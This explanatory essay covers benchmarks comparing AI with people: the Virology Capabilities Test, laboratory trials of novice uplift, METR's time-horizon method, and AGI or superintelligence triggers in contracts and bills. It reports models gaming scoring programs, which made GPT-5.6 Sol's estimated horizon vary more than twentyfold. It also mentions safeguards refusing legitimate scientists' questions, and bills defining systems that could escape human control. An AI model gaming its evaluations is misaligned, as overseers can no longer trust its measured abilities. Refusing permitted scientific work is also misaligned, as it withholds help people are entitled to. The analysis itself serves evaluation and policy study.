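The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures whether a model can help when an experiment goes wrong. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory problem, often with an image, and asks what caused it or what to do next. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, built the test. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. SecureBio required them to have at least a year of graduate research experience, and they averaged nearly six years. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then discarded any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

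For the human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions in the specialities they had named, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model when the results appeared in April 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test. Matching questions to specialities made the experts harder to beat, since a virologist would probably do worse on unfamiliar methods.

The experts' average looks low partly because of the scoring. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain that each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and the test-taker must identify all the correct ones. If a question has six statements and the test-taker judges each one independently, then:

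Right about 78% of statements: 0.78^6 = 23% of questions correct

Right about 87% of statements: 0.87^6 = 43% of questions correct

So a model could double the experts' score while being only moderately better at each judgment.

SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person had answered. o3 outscored 94% of the virologists, which is the source of the claim that it "outperforms 94% of experts". The 94% is a share of virologists, not of questions. It is also only a rough estimate, because each virologist answered only part of the test. An expert with a true success rate of 22% could easily score anywhere from 5% to 40% on 20 questions.

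The answer key is a consensus among a few virologists. SecureBio concluded that models are surprisingly good at finding the expert consensus and that individual experts are worse at it than expected. It also noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. When models outscore most of the people who could check the answers, it becomes hard to tell whether the model or the key is wrong.

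Scores have continued to rise, and SecureBio later tested an unreleased model that beat every other model it had tried on the VCT. On two related tests, SecureBio had to adjust older models' results because Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. A low raw score on such a test may now reflect a model's safeguards rather than a lack of knowledge.

### Novices at a computer

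Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices can use this knowledge. Ten people without science backgrounds answered questions from several biology tests, alternating between having AI models and only the internet. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program, each typically did one longer computer task with or without AI.

On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts who had the internet but no AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. However, the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question and the experts had 15 to 30, so the result compares novices who had AI and more time with experts who had neither. Experts with AI and the same 90 minutes might do better than either group.

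The paper's headline claim that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate also needs correcting. That figure is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology exercise, in which novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. The researchers had given everyone a published paper containing much of the necessary information, so the internet-only group did not have to find it. Measured uplift depends heavily on what the comparison group already has. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

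Models often did better alone than novices did with AI. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25%. Some of the capability a benchmark measures is lost when an inexperienced person has to ask the questions and decide which answers to believe.

### Novices in a laboratory

Answering questions about an experiment is different from doing one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. The participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, although half were from biological fields. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using AI. The AI group could use leading models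 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks that stand in for part of the work of making a virus. Four of 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%). The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

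People with AI did somewhat better on parts of the work. In cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger (79.7% to 62.5%) and significant, but this comparison is weaker evidence because AI might have affected who kept attending. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

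The researchers also combined evidence from all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no benefit. This estimate uses more of the data than the main result does, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished the core tasks.

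There was little earlier evidence of this kind. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot among Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no experience of laboratory biology, but it had at most ten participants.

### Why both results can be true

| | Virology Capabilities Test | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
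| Who did the work | AI models alone | Novices with AI | Novices with AI |
| Main comparison | Virologists | Novices without AI | Novices without AI |
| Task | Diagnose a described problem | Answer questions and write code | Carry out experiments |
| Result | o3 outscored 94% of experts | Large improvement | No clear improvement in the main outcome |

A VCT question contains an expert's description of the problem. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and describe them to the model. The novice must then judge the reply and follow it by hand. On one of Hong and colleagues' tasks, the models often gave wrong answers, which are hard for novices to recognise. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it.

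Good advice on one step also helps less when a procedure is long. If a procedure has ten steps and a novice has an 80% chance of completing each, the chance of finishing is 0.8^10, or 11%. Advice that raises the chance at one step to 90% raises the chance of finishing only to 12%. A model could therefore help a lot with one difficult step but barely change the chance of finishing.

The participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty per cent of those with AI never uploaded an image, although images can help a model diagnose a problem. But people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so there is little direct evidence that heavier use alone would have changed the outcome.

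### What a null result allows a regulator to say

A simple calculation from the counts in the main result gives a 95% interval for the difference in completion rates, from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. A regulator could not conclude from this that the models gave no uplift. If a policy required safeguards whenever a model raised novices' success rate by 5 points, as in the earlier example of five models, the trial would not show whether these models had crossed the threshold.

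The result does rule out a very large effect under these conditions. Hong and colleagues had planned for 40% of the AI group to finish, but only 5.2% did, with an interval of about 2% to 13%. This also surprised most people who had tried to predict the result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate forecasts, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

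| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, accurate forecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists greatly overestimated what novices could do without AI. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference between the groups is uncertain. It should still worry a company that relies on experts to estimate what novices could do with the tools of 2021, because too high a baseline would hide uplift from AI.

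Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters what the trial implied about risk. After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they would put the chance at 0.7%. These are only opinions, but they suggest that a fivefold increase in novices' success in the laboratory would raise the risk of an outbreak by a much smaller proportion.

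The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. The forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, but many had been wrong about the first trial. Better models might give fewer wrong answers, novices might learn to use them more effectively, and other companies might build tools that guide users through the work.

The trial also doesn't cover people with more training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, notes that uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields might use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A trained biologist can ask better questions and is more likely to spot a bad answer. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), wants trials with teams of experts, although experts would be harder to recruit and success would be harder to define for new research.

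### Which people, and under what conditions?

A claim that a model beats "humans" is incomplete unless it specifies which humans. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in AI research, recruits specialists and pays each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two of them attempt each task, and the best attempt serves as the baseline.

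On the VCT, the choice can reverse the verdict on the same score. If each virologist has a 22.1% chance of answering a question correctly and their successes are independent, the chance that at least one of several gets it right is:

Two virologists: 1 − 0.779^2 = 39%

Three virologists: 1 − 0.779^3 = 53%

| Human baseline | Score | Does o3, at 43.8%, beat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | Yes |
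| Average virologist, in own speciality | 22.1% | Yes |
| Better of two virologists on each question | About 39% | Yes |
| Best of three virologists on each question | About 53% | No |
| Best individual virologists | At least equal to o3 on their own questions | No |

The figures for two and three virologists are probably too high, because experts tend to find the same questions hard. The figures are also calculated as if the team could recognise the best answer, which a real team might fail to do. The novices' score comes from a sample of 60 questions. Still, a rule that refers only to "expert performance" could mean the score in any of the last four rows.

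The choice of baseline also affects when a rule applies. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the median virologist in February 2024, but no model in SecureBio's results outscored 90% of virologists until o3, 14 months later. For a rule about misuse, the average specialist is a reasonable baseline if the worry is that a model could replace the advice of an experienced colleague. The best expert or a team is more relevant if the worry is that a model could help produce something new. An average adult would be a poor baseline for either, since almost any recent model would exceed it.

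Testers then have to match the conditions for people and models. Wei and colleagues reviewed more than 100 human baselines and found that researchers often neither measure nor document them well enough to support claims of superhuman performance. They recommend that researchers define the population they want to represent, recruit a suitable sample, give people and models the same questions and instructions, and report the uncertainty in both sets of scores.

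Payment also matters, because a model can look better when participants are bored. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) found that studies of people making decisions with AI most often use bonuses for good performance. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the novices who answered written questions by the hour, without such bonuses. They argue that this gave the internet-only group little reason to cheat by using AI. But it also gave both groups less reason to try hard, and low effort might have hurt the internet-only group more, since AI can do much of the work for someone who isn't trying.

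*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for biological and chemical tests, turns many of these points into a checklist. A company should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. It should also report the average human score, or justify using another measure. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from three AI companies with the standard and found that the reports gave many of the recommended details inconsistently and left out a few.

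### Safeguards before proof

Developers added safeguards without waiting for laboratory trials. Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before Hong and colleagues' trial had begun. It had not established that the model crossed its threshold for helping people make biological weapons, but said it could no longer rule this out. Zhang and colleagues note that one factor in this decision was Anthropic's own trials, in which AI helped novices with plans for acquiring such weapons. They also point out that earlier uplift trials were very small, some with only 8 to 10 participants.

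OpenAI took the same precaution that July with ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks online, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. By May 2026 OpenAI had also applied its High level to a model in its faster "Instant" series, according to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The VCT had a more direct effect on xAI, which added safeguards because of the paper on the test, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) names biology as the area of highest concern because the model's abilities there "significantly exceed human expert baselines".

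These companies used comparisons with experts to make decisions about novices, which is defensible. A model that knows much less than a virologist is unlikely to give a novice expert help, so a low score could once reassure a company. A high score doesn't prove that the model would give a novice such help, but it removes the reassurance. The company then has to decide what to do without better evidence, and a precautionary policy requires safeguards until the evidence shows that they are unnecessary.

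In Hong and colleagues' trial, the models of summer 2025 did not clearly help novices finish the work, so the 2025 safeguards could look premature. Safeguards also have drawbacks, such as refusing legitimate questions from scientists. But the researcher writing for METR argues that companies should build them before a trial shows an urgent need, because developing them takes months and early use reveals faults. Leading companies released four new models while the trial was running, so a company that waited for such results would always be acting on evidence about older models.

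The same researcher proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests still predict real uplift. This would work only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it cannot do once people have downloaded an open-weight model. The researcher considers skilled staff a scarcer resource than money. Hong and colleagues' trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark.

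A company that adopts safeguards as a precaution should also decide what evidence would allow it to remove them. Under a non-inferiority rule, it would have to show that any uplift is below a stated limit. If the limit were 5 percentage points and about 6.6% of novices succeeded without AI, a trial of a model that gave no uplift would need about 390 people in each group, five times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of meeting the rule.

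## METR's time horizon: task length in human working time

In the virology studies, researchers compared how often people and models succeeded at a task. METR, the non-profit that assessed the pace of research at Anthropic, instead times skilled professionals on a task and uses their working time as a measure of its difficulty. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure partly because individual benchmarks saturate too quickly to compare models from different years.

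A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a single 1,000-hour task.

### How METR calculates a horizon

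The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out a certain type of file from four names. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and greatly speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.
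2. A model attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level of performance.
3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

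The curve has this formula:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula closely resembles the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The main difference is that Epoch estimates a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores, while METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people.

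Because the formula uses logarithms, it treats every doubling of task length as an equal increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 models. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

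### How reliable must the model be?

On the original suite, METR put Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. Those two points determine the whole curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so:

β = ln 4 / ln(289 / 27) = 0.585

A success rate of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so:

Task length at 95% = 289 / 19^(1 / 0.585) = about 2 minutes

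| Success rate | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52 hours | Extrapolated |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | 7 minutes | Extrapolated |
| 95% | 2 minutes | Extrapolated |
| 99% | 7 seconds | Extrapolated |

The extrapolated figures assume that the curve keeps its shape, which is doubtful for short tasks. Kwa and colleagues saw a jump in success rates between tasks of less than a minute and longer ones, which a smooth curve can't reproduce. If Nguyen and Fithian are right that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, the true 95% horizon could be shorter than two minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

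The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. On that assumption, Opus 4.5 would have an 80% horizon of 93 minutes and a 95% horizon of 21 minutes. METR's 80% figure is far lower, at 27 minutes, so the half-life model fits Opus 4.5 badly.

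The choice of success rate can decide whether a rule applies. If a duty began at a horizon of one hour, Opus 4.5 would be well above the threshold at a 50% success rate and well below it at 80%. A hacker who can try repeatedly might care about the 50% horizon, while a company that wants to leave a model unsupervised would need a much higher success rate.

Even so, retrying helps less than one would expect from a 50% success rate, because a model's attempts at the same task are not independent. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon at the time, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would probably not help much with the tasks it always failed.

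### The series and its limits

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 207 days since then. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks and estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
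|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The first four rows are METR's January figures. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which points out that the interval is too wide to show whether progress had accelerated.

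Changing the tasks can affect the measured time horizon as much as changing the model. GPT-5's horizon was 2.3 hours on the old suite and 3.6 hours on the new one, a rise of 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. A rule covering models with horizons of at least three hours would have exempted GPT-5 in December 2025 and covered it a month later. METR considers the new suite an improvement but admits that it had no rigid criteria for selecting tasks.

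To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. The new suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. In May 2026, it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least 16 hours" and warned that the suite could not reliably measure longer horizons.

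Near this limit, small changes in success rates produce large changes in the horizon. On a curve as shallow as the one for Opus 4.5, raising the success rate at a given task length from 50% to 60% doubles the horizon.

Cheating can greatly change a model's horizon. A model cheats when it gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a fault in the program. METR looks for suspicious runs with software and by hand, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore them. In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating runs as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A third way of counting them gave 71 hours. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. In METR's data, a gap that large would normally mean several generations of progress.

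On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse when the work required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

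### Whose working time?

METR's contractors work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible.

The people METR times, however, know little about a project before they start. METR compares them to new employees or freelancers, and thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of real faults in METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code, so a task that takes a contractor 40 hours would take a maintainer about two to eight hours. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the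 maintainers' times would.

Another problem is that, for tasks that take a minute or more, METR calculated human times only from successful attempts, which made up 286 of the 558 attempts in the original study. (A model that succeeds half the time at such tasks is thus not obviously less reliable than the people METR timed.) Leaving out the failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed much longer may have given up or run out of time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

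The same analysis found that if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all tasks equally moves every model's horizon by the same proportion. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. Long tasks would then look too short compared with easy ones, and growth would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

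Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the people timed are so few and unrepresentative that the chart means very little. This is too strong as a criticism of the trend, given how little the doubling time moved, but it is a serious objection to a legal threshold, which would depend on the level of the horizon.

### Clean tasks and real work

Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into the tasks but rejects the premise that human time measures their difficulty. Models still fail at some things that take people seconds, such as simple spatial puzzles, yet can do in seconds some things that would take people months. Within METR's suite, though, human time predicts success fairly well. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. Marcus's objection is stronger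 for work unlike the tasks in the suite.

METR accepts that its tasks cover only part of intellectual work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied a similar method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a single horizon for "AI" has no clear meaning unless the kind of work is specified.

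Critics also object that the tasks are unusually tidy. A program can score each one, the model does not have to deal with other people or agents, and few mistakes have lasting consequences. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. METR later found that performance also drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of a program scoring it. METR therefore replies that the rate of improvement may carry over to real work even if the measured time horizons do not.

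Recent data from companies support the second half of that reply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed real research tasks inside the company without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve fitted to the October figures crosses 50% success at a little over two hours. Even METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about five times as long. Success rates also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

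Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that benchmark horizons are badly misleading about real work. But part of the gap may arise because the two organisations based their task lengths on different people's time. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know the company's code, then two hours of their time could correspond to between 10 and 36 hours for METR's contractors, at the ratios measured on METR's software. Familiarity alone could then account for the gap, although nobody has measured the ratio at OpenAI.

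The evidence on growth is mixed. The same calculation gives a horizon of a little under an hour for the March figures, which implies a doubling about every five months. This is close to METR's benchmark trend, but each curve is based on only two points. Naam finds that, at 80% success, OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

### A rule that begins at one working week

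No law or major company policy appears to impose a duty when a model reaches a particular METR time horizon. Anthropic's October 2024 policy came close by setting a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, but it did not tie the checkpoint to METR's curve. A critic responding to OpenAI's framework proposed stopping development at a two-month horizon, but this remains a suggestion.

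A law that applied to any model with a horizon of one working week would have to define the week and specify the success rate. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software industry, uses 40 hours for a week, whereas a calendar week has 168. In METR's data, 80% horizons have been about 4 to 11 times shorter than 50% horizons. If horizons double every 131 days, a rule that required 80% success would take effect about 9 to 15 months later than one that required 50%.

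Such a rule would cover models that can complete a substantial, well-specified software project without help. This matters for hacking and automated AI research, where an overseer wants to know how much a model can do before a person has to step in. If the estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was right and the trend continued, the leading models would have reached the threshold around September 2026.

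The rule would miss dangers that do not involve long software projects. A model might give expert advice on a virology problem in a few minutes, or manipulate people in short conversations. Another might find a serious software flaw in an hour and repeat the work on a thousand programs, which METR would still count as a one-hour task. The rule would also miss a model that mainly helps people work faster.

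Classification near the threshold would be very uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.6 includes 40 hours, so its class would depend on whether the regulator or the developer bore the burden of proof. Someone would also have to test every relevant model. METR warns that its published results are not a complete record, and by mid-August 2026 it had no horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Developers have so far competed for high horizons, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, but a legal duty would give them a reason to want low ones.

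GPT-5.6 Sol would fall outside the class with a time horizon of 11.3 hours, but inside it with one of 71 or 270 hours. Counting cheating as failure is sensible for measuring skill, since a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task. In an oversight rule, however, this would give a model lighter duties because it cheated more. A regulator could avoid this by still counting cheating as failure when calculating the horizon, and treating frequent cheating as a separate reason for closer scrutiny.

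## Human-level performance as a trigger in contracts and bills

METR's time horizon compares models with people on software tasks. A few contracts and bills compare AI systems with people much more broadly. Researchers usually call a system that matches people across most mental work artificial general intelligence (AGI), and one that far exceeds them superintelligence. Neither term has an agreed definition, which is a serious problem when money or a prison sentence depends on whether a system meets it.

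### OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in the company in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

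The charter's definition of AGI is too loose to serve as a trigger. "Most" could refer to occupations, tasks or wages. Suppose a system outperforms people in 60 of 100 occupations, but those 60 account for only 40% of all pay. It would qualify as AGI if every occupation counted equally, but not if occupations were weighted by pay. The definition also leaves open which humans the system must outperform and whether physical work counts. The threshold may even change as AI improves. If AI translated documents for almost nothing, translation would make up a smaller share of paid work, and the work that remained valuable would increasingly be the work AI could not do.

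The companies apparently wanted a firmer criterion. The Information, as quoted by Willison, reported that their 2023 agreement treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to audit than general intelligence, but they are a poor measure of it. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, while a true AGI might earn much less if competitors sold equally good ones. Applying the criterion would also require a forecast, because a system "able" to generate the profits might qualify before it had earned anything.

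In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by the company. Such a declaration would matter less than before, because Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any developed after AGI. But if the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would end, as would Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to dispute it, so an outside panel made sense. The announcement did not specify who would sit on the panel, what evidence it would consider or what definition it would apply.

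Six months later the companies changed their agreement so that most of the money no longer depended on AGI. Under the amended agreement, which OpenAI (2026) announced in April, its payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence through 2032 is no longer exclusive. Willison infers that the AGI clause is dead. He is probably right about the payments, but the announcement does not mention the research methods, so the panel might still matter for those. OpenAI gave greater predictability as one benefit of the change, which came after the companies had tried a definition, a profit figure and a panel.

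### Superintelligence in two bills

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, was still before the U.S. Senate in February 2026. A year after its introduction, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence outright. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that they had not yet released the full text, but Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarises the bill's definition of superintelligence. Both bills cover a system that has the abilities they list or that someone could easily modify to have them.

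| Ability | Hawley and Blumenthal | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance | Required, across "most domains or tasks" | Enough by itself, across "a broad range of domains or tasks" |
| Works autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives | Required | Not required |
| Could change itself in ways that might escape human control | Required | Not required |
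| Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Not listed separately | Enough by itself |

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a finding that a system was superintelligent would have no direct legal effect, and no official would be responsible for making one. The duties start at 10^26 operations of training compute, the same fixed threshold that California and New York use. A developer above that threshold would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over its code, training data or model weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not release the system and would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill does not require the system to pass any test, so a developer that cooperated could release a model with alarming results.

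The Energy Department would use classified tests, including attempts to break the safeguards, to help Congress judge whether AI could become superintelligent. If that seemed likely, the department would propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, which could include nationalisation. A vague definition would do limited harm here, because Congress would still have to decide what to do.

Sanders and Casar attach much heavier consequences to a test that is much easier to meet. People could go to prison for up to 20 years and companies could face the "corporate death penalty" for trying to get around the ban. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A system would count as superintelligence if it matched people across a broad range of tasks. Existing models already write software, translate, answer science questions and summarise legal documents at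 least as well as many people. A developer would argue that "broad" means more than this, and a court would have to decide how much more. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, so the drafters would need a much clearer test.

The alternative test, the ability to disempower humanity, is an absolute threshold. It is closer to the harm that supporters of the ban worry about, but nobody could safely check for this ability by letting a system try, so an agency would have to infer it from tests of component skills such as hacking, deception and long-range planning.

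### A government name without a threshold

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, appears not to define "super intelligence". According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies committed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. These voluntary commitments concern companies that train and deploy frontier models, and they apply without anyone having to decide whether a model equals a person.

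Trump also signed an executive order that day telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that, for now, the new term means the same as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law. That definition covers ordinary software that makes predictions or recommendations, such as a program that suggests films. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition, but only Congress could enact it.

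After the midterm elections, Trump said the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). If companies had to use it in their filings, investors could not tell from the word how capable a system was. The requirement could also cause confusion if Congress took up the Sanders-Casar bill, since the same word would describe both a film recommender and a machine the bill would make illegal to build.

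### Two tests of professional work

A contract or law that depended on human-level work would need a way to test for it. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the closest matches to the charter's wording. It covers 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the American economy, all of them jobs that people do mostly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief, an engineering design or a nursing care plan, and produced their own version of each.

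Other professionals in the same occupation then judge whether the model's version is better than, as good as or worse than the human one, without being told which is which. The main score reported is usually the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83% for GPT-5.4.

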